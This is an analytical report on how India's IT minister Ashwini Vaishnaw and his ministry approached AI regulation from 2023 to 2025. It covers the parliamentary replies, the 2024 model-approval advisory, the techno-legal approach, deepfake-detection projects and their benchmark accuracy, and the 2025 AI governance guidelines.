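# Ashwini Vaishnaw on regulating AI: innovation first, and whether India needs an AI law

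## The April 2023 reply to Parliament: no AI law under consideration

In April 2023 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's Minister of Electronics and Information Technology since July 2021, told Parliament that the government was not considering an AI-specific law, meaning an act of Parliament written for AI and applying across sectors. His ministry, MeitY, leads on AI policy. In 2025 he said that where innovation and regulation conflict, the government leans towards innovation. By 2026 MeitY was moving towards a dedicated AI law.

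MeitY drafts technology legislation, issues rules under it and funds a good deal of public AI infrastructure. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India drawing on seventeen anonymous interviews, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) found that the ministry favours light-touch regulation while other parts of the government want more intervention.

India already had laws that applied to AI. The Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) punishes offences such as impersonation by computer, whatever software the offender uses. It also governs intermediaries, the Indian legal term for services that carry or host other people's content, such as social media platforms. Section 79 gives them safe harbour, meaning they aren't liable for what users post if they meet the duties set out in the IT Rules of 2021. MeitY can amend these rules without a new act, as it later did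 to deal with deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings that pass for real ones.

In August 2023, Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which governs the processing of digital personal data. Mohanty and Sahu list training AI models on such data without consent among the harms the Act can address. Several parties objected to the bill in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, and The News Minute's *‘Dilutes RTI Act, violates privacy’* (2023) recorded long-running worries about the power the bill gives the government. The European Union, by contrast, has put its main AI rules into a single AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on the riskiest.

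### The written reply of 5 April 2023

Shyam Singh Yadav, the member for Jaunpur in Uttar Pradesh, asked what the government was doing to regulate the growth of AI. Vaishnaw answered on 5 April 2023 in a written reply, which formally records the government's position. According to a PTI news agency report in Deccan Herald, he wrote that the government "is not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial ...".

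The Lok Sabha Secretariat's *Lok Sabha Debates* (2023) shows that the chair called Question 461 in Yadav's name that morning, protesting members gathered near the table, and the House adjourned at 11.02, losing its question hour. The proceedings do not give the subject of Question 461, so it is unclear whether it was the one on AI. Without a question hour, no member could ask a minister a follow-up that morning, and Vaishnaw's sentence went onto the record without any explanation of what he meant by "growth".

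Vaishnaw acknowledged the risks of bias and discrimination in decisions, privacy violations, a lack of transparency in AI systems, and doubt about who is responsible when those systems cause harm. He pointed out that the National Strategy for AI, published in June 2018 by the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, had already listed them all. He said central and state agencies had begun to standardise responsible AI and promote best practice, and that NITI Aayog had published papers on the subject, though none of these measures was binding. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, his junior minister at MeitY, was franker about the limits of this effort. CIO Insider India's *The Government is not Considering any Law to Regulate the Growth* reported him as saying that, nearly five years after the strategy, there were no guiding principles for ministries that build or deploy AI, only encouragement to be clear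 about what they wanted it for.

In its reply, the government gave economic and administrative reasons for promoting AI. It described AI as a significant and strategic area for the country that would have "a kinetic effect for the growth of entrepreneurship and business", according to the IANS report in Lokmat Times, *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country* (2023). The government also wanted to use AI itself to give citizens personalised services through digital public platforms. Much of the coverage includes a similar phrase, "kinetic enabler" of the digital economy, which IANS took from an earlier interview with Chandrasekhar.

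Most of the rest was a list of programmes, and computing power took up a good part of it. MeitY and a state computing centre, C-DAC, had started a trial of a shared platform for AI research called AIRAWAT, with a machine rated at 200 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) and room to grow to five times that. The National Informatics Centre, which runs government IT, had set up AI facilities of 7 petaflops in Delhi and 5 in Kolkata. Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*, from a news site covering startups, has the fullest inventory of the remainder:

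- Future Skills PRIME, to retrain IT workers in fields such as AI
- an open data platform with about 601,000 government data sources
- Bhashini, which builds AI tools for Indian languages
- GENESIS, meant to fund 10,000 startups over five years, mainly outside the largest cities
- centres of excellence offering startups shared workspace and contacts

The only item on Inc42's list that resembles regulation is a draft National Data Governance Policy, meant to set terms of access to data. The government had finished consulting on it. So the programmes mainly promote AI in India and do little to address the four risks Vaishnaw had just named.

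### Two open letters

The reply came at an awkward time, soon after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter in late March asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause.

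An Indian letter followed on 3 April, two days before the reply, from three people who were hard to dismiss as hostile to technology or the government. Sridhar Vembu ran the software company Zoho, Sharad Sharma had co-founded the software industry think tank iSPIRT, and Rajiv Kumar was a former vice chairman of NITI Aayog, whose papers Vaishnaw would cite.

In the text quoted in Metro Vaartha's *Eminent faces warn of catastrophic consequences of AI for humanity*, the three first argued that AI could let a developing country "pole-vault the traditional, linear growth paths", and that a population with a median age of 29 could become much more productive. But they also warned that it could put millions of jobs at risk "almost overnight", and that the people building generative models could not explain some of the abilities that emerged in them. They endorsed the debate that the Future of Life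 Institute had called for, and urged India to use a pause to draw up its own blueprint for AI development. They also wanted India and other countries to agree on rules to keep future AI within ethical limits.

Vembu went further under his own name. On Twitter, as reported in Inc42's *AI Could Be Potentially Catastrophic, Need Regulation To Tame It*, he advised policymakers to impose strict openness requirements on AI and to call the bluff of any provider that threatened to leave. He worried that if machines one day produced everything without human labour, people would have no wages to buy the goods with, and a monopoly that owned the machines could charge what it liked. His tweets called for binding conditions on companies, a more specific demand than the letter's call for a national debate and a plan.

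Members of the Lok Sabha submit questions roughly two weeks ahead, so Yadav had almost certainly asked his before the Indian letter appeared, and Vaishnaw's answer should not be read as a rebuttal. Coverage abroad nonetheless contrasted the reply with the calls for a pause. Gizmodo (2023) called it a "bold proclamation" and judged India more committed to a hands-off approach than China. It also offered a plausible motive, which was that India was late to AI. AI investment there had come to about $3.24 billion the previous year, against $47.4 billion in the United States, and looser rules might attract founders who felt constrained elsewhere.

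Indian technologists were divided. Vikas Kakkar, founder of amara.ai, told Analytics India Magazine for its article *India Backs Off on AI Regulation. But Why?* that AI could put people out of work in manufacturing, transport and customer service. The magazine concluded that the government should not wait for harm before acting. Utpal Chakraborty of Allied Digital thought it was time to regulate AI, provided this did not slow its adoption, and neither he nor Kakkar was asking for a pause.

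### How little the reply ruled out

Vaishnaw's reply was narrower than the headlines, which reported it as "no plans to regulate AI". The phrase "is not considering" described the government's position on one day in April, and he made no commitment about what it would do later. He also referred only to regulating AI's *growth*, a word that seems to have come from Yadav's question. A government can leave growth alone and still regulate how people use AI.

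MeitY was already doing some of that. On 3 April, two days before the reply, Chandrasekhar answered a question on deepfakes in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha. Jawhar Sircar, an opposition member, had asked whether the government was studying foreign rules such as China's, which had taken effect in January. Bhattacharjee (2023) reported in *Rules on AI cast specific obligation on intermediaries for safeguarding users* that Chandrasekhar relied on existing law, saying platforms had to exercise due diligence under the IT Rules or lose their safe harbour. In February the ministry had also written to large platforms telling them to remove impersonations within the time the rules allow after a complaint from the victim or an order from a court or government agency. The government amended the IT Rules again on 6 April, the day after Vaishnaw's reply, according to a later written reply by the Ministry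 of Electronics and Information Technology, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The Digital India Act, MeitY's proposed successor to the IT Act, is harder to reconcile with what he wrote. Chandrasekhar had presented it at a public consultation in Bangalore in March 2023, and the ministry's blueprint explicitly included the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". Kamesh Shekar of The Dialogue, a policy think tank, noticed this at the time and told Analytics India Magazine that AI developers would be subject to the coming data protection law and possibly the new act as well.

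The two statements can be reconciled on a legalistic reading. The Digital India Act was to be a general internet law with a part on AI, so it was arguably not a law on the growth of AI, and it was a long way from a bill. According to a participant's account on Mondaq (2023), Chandrasekhar said the process would take "however long it takes". But an ordinary member of Parliament who read "not considering bringing a law or regulating" would not have guessed that the same ministry had just proposed to regulate high-risk AI. Mohanty and Sahu treat the episode as one of several shifts between hands-off and interventionist positions, which they trace to disagreement inside the government. Their explanation seems better, though it rests partly on officials who spoke anonymously.

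### From "not considering" to "user harm"

Vaishnaw qualified his position within six weeks. On 16 May he told the *Times of India* that every country was asking what the regulatory framework should be, that the digital ministers of the G7 group of rich democracies were seriously concerned, and that "this is not one country's issue". He mentioned intellectual property, copyright and algorithmic bias. Asked whether AI would need separate regulation, he indicated that things would move in that direction, and said that all countries would have to arrive at "some co-operative framework". The newspaper's report, *India for international framework to regulate AI platforms like ChatGPT* (2023), opened with the stronger claim that the government was considering a framework and would draft any law with like-minded nations. Vaishnaw's quoted remarks are looser and don't promise an Indian law, but he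 had plainly moved away from the April position that the government was not considering regulation.

On 9 June, Chandrasekhar said the government would regulate AI, or any other technology, "through the prism of user harm". PTI reported his remarks, which Udayavani carried in *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023). Under this approach, rules would target harm to the people who use a service rather than the underlying technology. The government planned to do this through the Digital India Act. He also played down the fear behind the Indian letter, saying AI posed no threat to jobs for the next few years, though it might after five to seven.

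Anurag Mehra (2023), who teaches engineering and policy at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, called this a U-turn in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, but he still wanted the government to hold off on a comprehensive law. He argued that such a law would quickly become outdated, as early drafts of the EU's AI Act had paid little attention to generative AI until ChatGPT arrived. He thought India could watch how European and American rules worked out, catalogue the specific harms AI was doing at home, and deal with each through an existing agency or a targeted regulation.

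Mehra's argument for delay does not rely on Vaishnaw's main premise. Mehra thought India had little need to worry about stifling innovation, since fundamental AI development was happening elsewhere. He also found Chandrasekhar's reassurance on jobs only partly right, because so much Indian employment consists of routine, low-skill tasks that AI can already do. His case for delay therefore assumes that India will use the time to prepare. It is much weaker if nobody compiles the catalogue, and in November 2024 Mohanty and Sahu still could not find a credible classification of AI risks for India based on evidence of harm.

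At least one official answer on much the same subject later in 2023 left out the April statement that the government was not considering an AI law. In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), a written reply of 6 December, Chandrasekhar repeated the passage on bias, privacy, transparency and responsibility almost word for word. He then pointed to the new data protection act, the IT Act and the IT Rules, and accepted that emerging technologies needed a framework with guardrails. The omission may not mean much, since a different minister was answering a differently worded question.

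The Digital India Act remained a proposal. Mohanty and Sahu reported in late 2024 that MeitY was considering amending the IT Act instead, because that would take less time. When the ministry acted against AI companies in March 2024, it issued an advisory, which needed no vote in Parliament and whose legal force was disputed.

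## 2024: the model-approval advisory, a promised law and the call for consensus

### The advisory of 1 March

The March advisory grew out of a dispute with Google. In February 2024 a journalist asked Gemini, the company's AI model, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist". The answer caused outrage and the government accused Google of bias, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024). Chandrasekhar, still Vaishnaw's junior minister at MeitY, said the answer violated the IT Rules. On 24 February he told Google that explaining that a model was unreliable did not exempt a platform from the law, and that India's digital "nagriks", or citizens, "are not to be experimented on", PTI reported in Rediff's *Digital Nagriks Not To Be Experimented On, Warns MoS IT To Google* (2024). Vaishnaw also criticised Google, saying at an event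 that it had to train Gemini's models properly and that "racial biases and many other biases will not be tolerated", according to *Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment*, a reposted Hindustan Times report.

A general election was due to begin in April, and MeitY was already worried about deepfakes. It had written to platforms about them on 26 December 2023, and it presented the letter of 1 March as a sequel. In MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), the ministry complained that intermediaries and platforms were failing in their duties under the IT Rules. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, sets out what the ministry now wanted them to do:

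- get explicit government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to users on the "Indian Internet"
- warn users, for instance through a consent pop-up, that the output might be wrong
- label anything that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, so that users could identify the intermediary or the first originator
- prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the integrity of elections
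- report within 15 days on what they had done

MeitY wanted immediate compliance and warned that failure "would result in penal consequences". It probably could not have punished companies for ignoring the permission requirement. An advisory does not create binding rules in Indian law, and nothing in the IT Rules required a company to get permission before launching software.

On 4 March, Vaishnaw described the advisory in milder terms than the letter had. As PTI reported in Rediff's *AI Model Testing*, he said it was not binding and was meant to tell firms to test AI models before releasing them, citing "citizen's safety, democratic process". Without naming Google, he added that some people had apologised for uploading a model they had not tested properly. *India Advises Pre-Approval for New AI Deployments by Tech Firms*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that he also said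 the ministry had AI for social media in mind, not AI for agriculture or health care.

In the remarks PTI reported, he did not mention permission. A company can test its own model without asking anyone, but a permission rule lets officials decide whether the public can use it.

Chandrasekhar added to the confusion by writing on X that the advisory applied to "significant" platforms and not to startups. He did not define "significant", and a post on his personal account could hardly amend an official letter. He also called the new rules "the future of regulation" in India, which was hard to reconcile with Vaishnaw's assurance that they were not binding.

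Much of the industry was hostile to the advisory. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to the legal site IPRMENTLAW. Startups warned that it could kill their ventures before they had built anything, and that it would favour large firms that could afford to comply. Nachiappan, in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a brief for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, added that MeitY had not explained which platforms it meant or what counted as "under-tested and unreliable". The second omission was probably more serious, because all large language models make mistakes and so, read literally, the advisory required government permission for every one of them.

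### Labels instead of permission

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, as the status reports were falling due. According to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*, companies no longer needed approval and only had to label under-tested or unreliable models to warn users of possible errors. The ministry also dropped the status report and the demand that firms find a way to identify a message's originator. It kept the passages on bias, elections, pop-ups and labels for deepfakes. At the time, it had not put either version online.

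JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, attributes the change to ambiguities in the first letter. Nachiappan went further and took the reversal as evidence of a nimble government handing responsibility back to companies. This seems generous, because although MeitY corrected itself within two weeks, it could have learned of most of these problems beforehand by asking startups. The second advisory was also stricter in one respect. IAPP points out that it widened the stated consequences of non-compliance, so that users as well as platforms might face prosecution, under general criminal law as well as the IT Act. Mohanty and Sahu found the second advisory still in force in November 2024.

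An official also told Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. The official did not want to be named, and Mohanty and Sahu do not identify the agency. MeitY officials also had a motive to disown a letter that had embarrassed the ministry. Still, the claim would explain why Vaishnaw defended testing but not the permission requirement. It explains less about the rest of the advisory, since both of MeitY's ministers had publicly attacked Gemini before the letter went out, and the passages on deepfakes continued the ministry's own work from December.

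On 7 March, between the two advisories, MeitY was nominally asking companies to get permission to launch AI models while the cabinet agreed to subsidise their development. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission that day, a five-year programme worth about $1.3 billion for computing power, datasets, training, startups and safety research.

### A law "after the elections"

Three weeks after the climbdown, Vaishnaw was promising legislation. Business Today's *Indian govt to frame new AI law to protect rights of news* (2024), citing his remarks to the Economic Times, reported on 5 April that the government was considering an AI law to protect news publishers and content creators and to reduce harm to users. The law could stand alone or form part of the planned Digital India Act.

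His main concern in that interview was money. Publishers such as the New York Times were suing AI developers for training models on their articles, and Vaishnaw wanted a law that would be "strong on securing the rights and sharing the proceeds" while leaving plenty of room for innovation. He said the transition to AI should not be disruptive because "lakhs of livelihoods" (a lakh is 100,000) depended on it. The government had considered a self-regulatory body but decided it would not be enough. *India Plans New AI Law to Safeguard Media and Content Creators*, in The Hans India, quotes him as saying, "We think that this regulation should be done by legislative method." He said the government had already consulted the industry and would start a formal consultation after the elections.

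He repeated the promise on 10 April at an event hosted by a women journalists' organisation, giving different reasons. "After the elections, we will bring the legislation, a regulation for the sector," he said, according to The Tribune. He said the global debate was about who should be liable for fake news or fake images on social media, and that even the most liberal nations knew technologies like AI could do harm if left unchecked. He cited a European counterpart who had told him that social media had "damaged institutions built over the years". He described India's approach as a "balance of innovation and regulation".

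A year after telling Parliament that no law was under consideration, Vaishnaw was giving a rough date for one, but it was not clear what it would be about. Sharing proceeds with publishers is a question of copyright and contract over the material that goes into a model. Liability for fake images concerns a model's output, and most of the duties would fall on social media platforms, which may not have built the model. A single act could cover both, but he never explained how. Mohanty and Sahu objected that he had not shown why the government should intervene in contracts between creators and publishers.

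Modi's government won the election, Vaishnaw kept MeitY, and Jitin Prasada replaced Chandrasekhar as junior minister. Opening the Global IndiaAI Summit in New Delhi on 3 July, Vaishnaw spoke of a "huge realisation" over the past year about "dangers, risks and threats to our social institutions", and said the elections had shown how big a threat disinformation could be, the Hindustan Times (2024) reported. His view of the dangers had not changed since April, but the government brought no AI bill to Parliament that year. Two years later it was still only considering a central law, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

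A committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which handles copyright, later took up the proposal on creators' rights. It said AI firms should pay royalties to a new copyright society once they commercialise their models. Nasscom, the technology industry's main association, had one seat on the committee and dissented, The Hindu reported. The copyright scheme was much narrower than the AI law Vaishnaw had described.

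### Two answers in December

In December 2024 members of Parliament asked Vaishnaw about the law again. *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, a survey by CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, counted roughly 80 to 100 questions on AI in that winter session.

Rajeev Shukla, a member of the opposition Congress party in the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the government was planning a law to regulate the use of AI, and requested details if it was and reasons if it was not. Vaishnaw's written reply of 6 December, published as MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), answers all five parts of the question together and does not say whether a law was planned. He began with the government's concept of "AI for All" and its aim of a safe and trusted internet, then described India's place in international AI rankings. He named hallucination, bias, misinformation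 and deepfakes as challenges, and accepted "the need to create guardrails".

India already had most of the guardrails he listed. He cited the IT Rules, the 2023 data protection act, an advisory group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser that was working on an "India-specific regulatory AI framework", and a committee on deepfakes. He left out his April promise and the March advisory, although the advisory was the only document MeitY had written specifically to control the release of AI models. The Rajya Sabha's records list the reply as a written answer, so Shukla apparently had no chance to press him.

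Members of the Lok Sabha got that chance on 11 December, when the House held its first question hour after days of disruption. The listed question was about training workers, two research projects and international cooperation, and Vaishnaw did not mention a law in his written reply, MeitY's *AI Governance and Development* (2024). A member then asked in a follow-up whether the government planned to bring one.

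He answered that some things needed debate, and that the government could come up with a new law "if the House agrees and if there is a consensus in the society". He added, "We are open to the idea." PTI's report, in The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024), led with the government's openness to a law regulating AI, but most of Vaishnaw's answer was about "the accountability of social media". IANS's *Addressing ethical challenges of AI, making social media accountable on fake news* quotes him more fully. He called this accountability a major challenge for societies across the world, particularly over fake news and fake narratives. He saw difficulty in reconciling freedom of speech with accountability and "a proper real news network".

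He had said much the same two weeks earlier without mentioning AI. On 27 November, answering a question in the Lok Sabha on social media and streaming services, he complained that the editorial checks of the traditional press had weakened and that platforms had become a place for "uncontrolled expression", including vulgar content. He called for "societal consensus" and stricter laws, and wanted a parliamentary committee to take up the matter as a priority, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Union Minister of Information and Broadcasting highlights the need to strengthen existing* (2024). By then Vaishnaw also ran the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, so the subject fell within his portfolio.

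The December answer is therefore weak evidence that Vaishnaw was becoming more supportive of an AI-specific law. He was responding to a question about AI and said the government was open to legislation, but the law he described would make platforms answerable for false content whether or not anyone had used AI to make it. It would not obviously cover a bank's biased lending model or a hospital's faulty diagnostic software.

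Two days after Vaishnaw's remark, Dola Sen, a Rajya Sabha member, asked whether the government planned a dedicated AI regulator and whether it had made any laws on the ethical use of AI. Prasada's reply, MeitY's *Dedicated Regulatory Authority for AI* (2024), has several pages on training schemes, computing power and eight research projects, including a set of tools for assessing the fairness of AI models. He answered neither question directly and did not repeat that the government was open to a law.

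### Whose consensus?

Vaishnaw named the House and society as the parties that had to agree. Companies clearly had influence, as the retreat of 15 March shows, but he never said that a law depended on their consent, either in April or in December. In April he claimed their support, saying that the government had consulted companies and that big technology firms "appreciate the importance of the issue". He had also rejected self-regulation, which many of them preferred, as insufficient.

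He also did not say how much agreement would be enough or who would judge. The government does not need a consensus to legislate. It had passed the data protection act in 2023 over the objections of several parties, so asking for one here was a political choice. There is a reasonable case for that choice, since a law on fake narratives gives someone the power to decide which narratives are fake, and a government with a bare majority should be wary of taking that power alone. Requiring consensus also made it easy to put the law off indefinitely.

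Mohanty and Sahu's study, published three weeks before the oral answer, is the best available check on whether a consensus existed. They drew on closed-door and public discussions and on their seventeen interviews with senior officials, industry executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. They found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for now. Most also accepted that existing laws could deal with many of the risks, that a few risks might need new rules, and that the government should encourage self-regulation at this stage. None of the industry representatives they interviewed wanted a standalone law. One academic asked for "more guidelines, less hard-coded legislation".

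There was less agreement than this suggests. One group of lawyers wanted a separate law to address harms that appear only after companies have deployed AI widely. A key official told Mohanty and Sahu that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. People also disagreed about whether AI's risks were new. One technology executive thought they were not, while several experts thought existing law could not deal with them. One expert gave the example of a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis and then uses it to train a model without the patient's knowledge, a case in which rules based on consent fail.

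They also disagreed about self-regulation. Some officials thought only binding rules would contain certain risks. One scholar called the argument that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that suits established companies, and an executive doubted the government trusted big technology firms enough for self-regulation to work. Mohanty and Sahu recommended self-regulation for at least the next six to twelve months. They thought it would be relatively efficient, while binding rules would be costly. They also thought co-regulation, in which the government develops or endorses standards for industry, was not working in India.

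Vaishnaw seems more likely to have meant a law on fake news and platforms than a comprehensive AI law. What limited consensus the study found was against a comprehensive law. It can't show whether there was consensus on a law covering fake news and platforms, because its seventeen interviewees were AI policy specialists, who don't represent the Lok Sabha or Indian society. Mohanty and Sahu themselves thought existing law could broadly handle deepfakes, provided regulators made clear who was liable.

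The Principal Scientific Adviser's group, which Vaishnaw had cited to Shukla, took a similar view. On 7 January 2025 its subcommittee published a draft report for consultation. According to CeRAI's summary, the subcommittee argued that many laws already applied to AI and that departments and regulators needed more capacity to use them. It proposed a committee to coordinate ministries, a technical secretariat to advise that committee and a national database of AI incidents. It also wanted a sub-group to work with MeitY on the Digital India Act, which was still a proposal.

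## The techno-legal approach of 2025: technical safeguards before new statutes

The subcommittee's draft also proposed moving from "command-and-control" regulation to a techno-legal approach, according to the Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025). Vaishnaw soon adopted the phrase, calling India's way of regulating AI "pragmatic" and "techno-legal" in *The digital path to a developed India* (2025), an article published under his own name in the Hindustan Times on 6 March.

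Vaishnaw contrasted the techno-legal approach with "heavy-handed" regulation, which he said risked stifling innovation, and with governance left to the market, which he said often concentrated power in a few hands. In the version on the Press Information Bureau's site, he wrote that the government was investing in technological safeguards "rather than relying solely on legislation". It was funding universities, including the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), to build tools against deepfakes, privacy violations and cyberattacks. His wording doesn't rule out legislation, but he didn't say which risks would need it.

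Vaishnaw was blunter on 15 September, when NITI Aayog launched a roadmap for AI and economic growth and a collection of technology case studies. He said that when regulation and innovation conflict, "we tend to tilt more towards innovation", according to a PTI report in Daily Excelsior, *India adopts techno legal approach for AI safety*. He criticised countries that "pass a law, and then believe that AI safety will come", and said India would let people use the technology and "evolve into getting the right regulatory structure". Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* quotes him saying that regulatory structures "can follow". At the same event, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called for "soft regulation" and promised a regulatory sandbox in which financial firms could test AI under controlled conditions.

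There is a good argument for putting technical safeguards first. A ban on forged videos achieves little if nobody can tell which videos are forged, and lawmakers usually write better rules once they have seen how people use a technology. But Vaishnaw was unfair to Europe, whose AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards and testing. Many rules also conflict little with innovation. Punishing someone who publishes forged sexual images of a classmate hardly affects AI developers, so favouring innovation doesn't settle whether to have such a rule.

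### One problem for each institution

Vaishnaw's alternative to a law was the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which he described as a "virtual institute" made up of existing institutions, each working on one problem. IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the IndiaAI Mission, publishes a list of problems and invites proposals. A committee picks the winners, who build the tools. In the round that opened in December 2024, IndiaAI received more than 400 proposals and chose five, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). It had chosen eight projects in an earlier round, which the Bureau described in an annex.

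These are the projects closest to the three kinds of tool that Vaishnaw usually mentions:

| Problem | Builders | What they are building |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Saakshya, a framework for detecting and governing deepfakes |
| Deepfakes | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic services | AI Vishleshak, a detector for forged audio, video and signatures |
| Deepfakes | IIT Kharagpur | A real-time detector for faked voices |
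| Bias | IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data and training methods that reduce bias |
| Bias | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Less biased medical image analysis and diagnosis |
| Bias | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | A test for gender bias in language models for agriculture |
| Unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | A way to remove chosen material from open-source generative models |

A deepfake detector is usually a model trained on many real and forged clips. It gives each new clip a score, and a person has to choose the score above which to treat a clip as fake. Bias tools can work before, during or after training. IIT Roorkee's project, for example, generates artificial data to correct a skewed dataset and changes how the model learns from it. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer reproduces certain material, such as a person's face. This takes much less computing than training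 a new model without that material.

By early 2026 the government had announced many projects but shown little sign of finished tools. In September 2025 Vaishnaw said that IIT Jodhpur's detection algorithms were achieving very high accuracy, according to Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*, which gives no figure. IndiaAI announced Saakshya three weeks later, so he was probably describing earlier work. In November a MeitY committee still listed deploying the deepfake and bias tools as work to be done.

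The budget is also hard to reconcile with the importance he gave these tools. "Safe & Trusted AI", the part of the IndiaAI Mission that pays for them, gets ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) over five years. That is about 0.2% of the mission's budget, based on figures in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). Computing power gets more than 200 times as much. This is very little money for tools meant to reduce the need for new laws, although research grants are cheap next to chips and the government may fund similar work elsewhere.

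### A forged video, from upload to court

Someone could upload a forged video of a candidate for office admitting to taking a bribe. Indian courts do hear broadly similar cases. In July 2026, the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of deepfakes of Raghav Chadha, a member of the Rajya Sabha, according to IAPP.

The platform could run a detector on the video when it arrives, but having a good detector doesn't oblige the platform to use it, and scanning everything produces a lot of false alarms. In a hypothetical case, a platform receives a million videos, of which 1,000 are forged, and its detector catches 90% of the forgeries but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos. It flags 900 forgeries and 49,950 genuine videos, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged videos are fake. Deleting them all would remove tens of thousands of genuine videos posted by people who did nothing wrong, and sending them all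 to human reviewers would mean someone has to pay for the reviewers.

Suppose the detector misses a fake video of a candidate, and the candidate complains. The law then matters more than the software, because a platform that ignores a valid complaint can lose its safe harbour under the IT Rules. MeitY added specific duties on labelling and removal in 2026. If the police investigate, a forensic laboratory will want the account records and the original file, since each round of copying and compression can destroy traces of forgery. The platform has both, so someone needs the legal power to make it preserve and hand them over.

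In court, the uploader's lawyer will ask how often the detector is wrong and whether anyone has tested it on videos in the candidate's language. Neither question can be answered from a score of 0.87 alone, which is one reason the builders of AI Vishleshak want their system to explain its findings. Even a perfect detector would only establish that the video is fake. The judge would still need evidence about the people involved and a rule about liability to decide who made the video, whether the platform shares the blame and what the candidate is owed.

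If the same software wrongly flags a genuine video as fake, a corrupt candidate can produce an expert report saying that the confession never happened.

### How often detectors fail

Recent tests suggest that this is a serious worry. *BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tested existing detectors on videos from outside their training data. It measured AUC, which is roughly how often a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine video. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect detector 100. The best detector scored 79.79. Those that used both sound and picture averaged 74.27, against 71.44 for those that used only the picture. Nearly all of them did worse when a video combined a faked picture with real audio.

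*AuViRe* (2025) presents a detector that looks for mismatches between speech and lip movements and estimates how much of a clip has been manipulated. On real-world videos, at one cutoff, it missed 8 of 146 fakes but flagged 141 of 225 genuine clips, so just over half of the clips it flagged were genuine. That error rate might be acceptable for a platform selecting clips for human review, but it would not be acceptable in court.

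*MAVOS-DD* (2025) found that detectors lost accuracy on fakes made with methods absent from their training data, and some detectors lost much more than others. Training one detector on more languages helped it to generalise, which is encouraging for a country as multilingual as India. None of these tests covered the IndiaAI projects, so Saakshya may well do better. Vaishnaw's claim of "very high accuracy" means little, however, until someone publishes Saakshya's results on unfamiliar videos.

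There is less evidence on unlearning, but it looks more encouraging. *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025) describes DUGE, a method that removes concepts from an image generator one after another while trying to preserve its other abilities. DUGE scored over 95% on average in a user study, which shows that people were mostly satisfied with the images they saw, but not that a determined user couldn't recover a removed concept.

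Vaishnaw could reasonably reply that a law against deepfakes also depends on somebody identifying them, so bad detectors weaken the legal approach too. Their failures matter most if a policy relies on detection alone, which he has not proposed.

### Guidelines instead of a law

On 5 November 2025 MeitY published the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines. After an earlier draft received more than 2,500 submissions, a committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras wrote the guidelines. Its members included Amlan Mohanty, who co-wrote the 2024 Carnegie India study, and Sharad Sharma, who had signed the Indian open letter of 2023.

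The committee adapted seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance:

- trust as the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- systems that are understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) supports "innovation over restraint", which sounds like Vaishnaw's position, but words it more cautiously. It says responsible innovation should take priority over restraint "all other things being equal". Read literally, this favours innovation only when the two options are otherwise equal. Vaishnaw's version favours it whenever the two conflict, even when the risk is large.

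The committee thought that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks and that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". Sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank in finance, would enforce the rules in their own fields. The committee advised them to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary, which comes close to repudiating the March 2024 advisory. But it also wanted an urgent review of gaps in the law. It recommended amending the IT Act to settle how the act classifies AI systems, and doubted that safe harbour covers many systems that generate content. It listed new laws as a long-term step.

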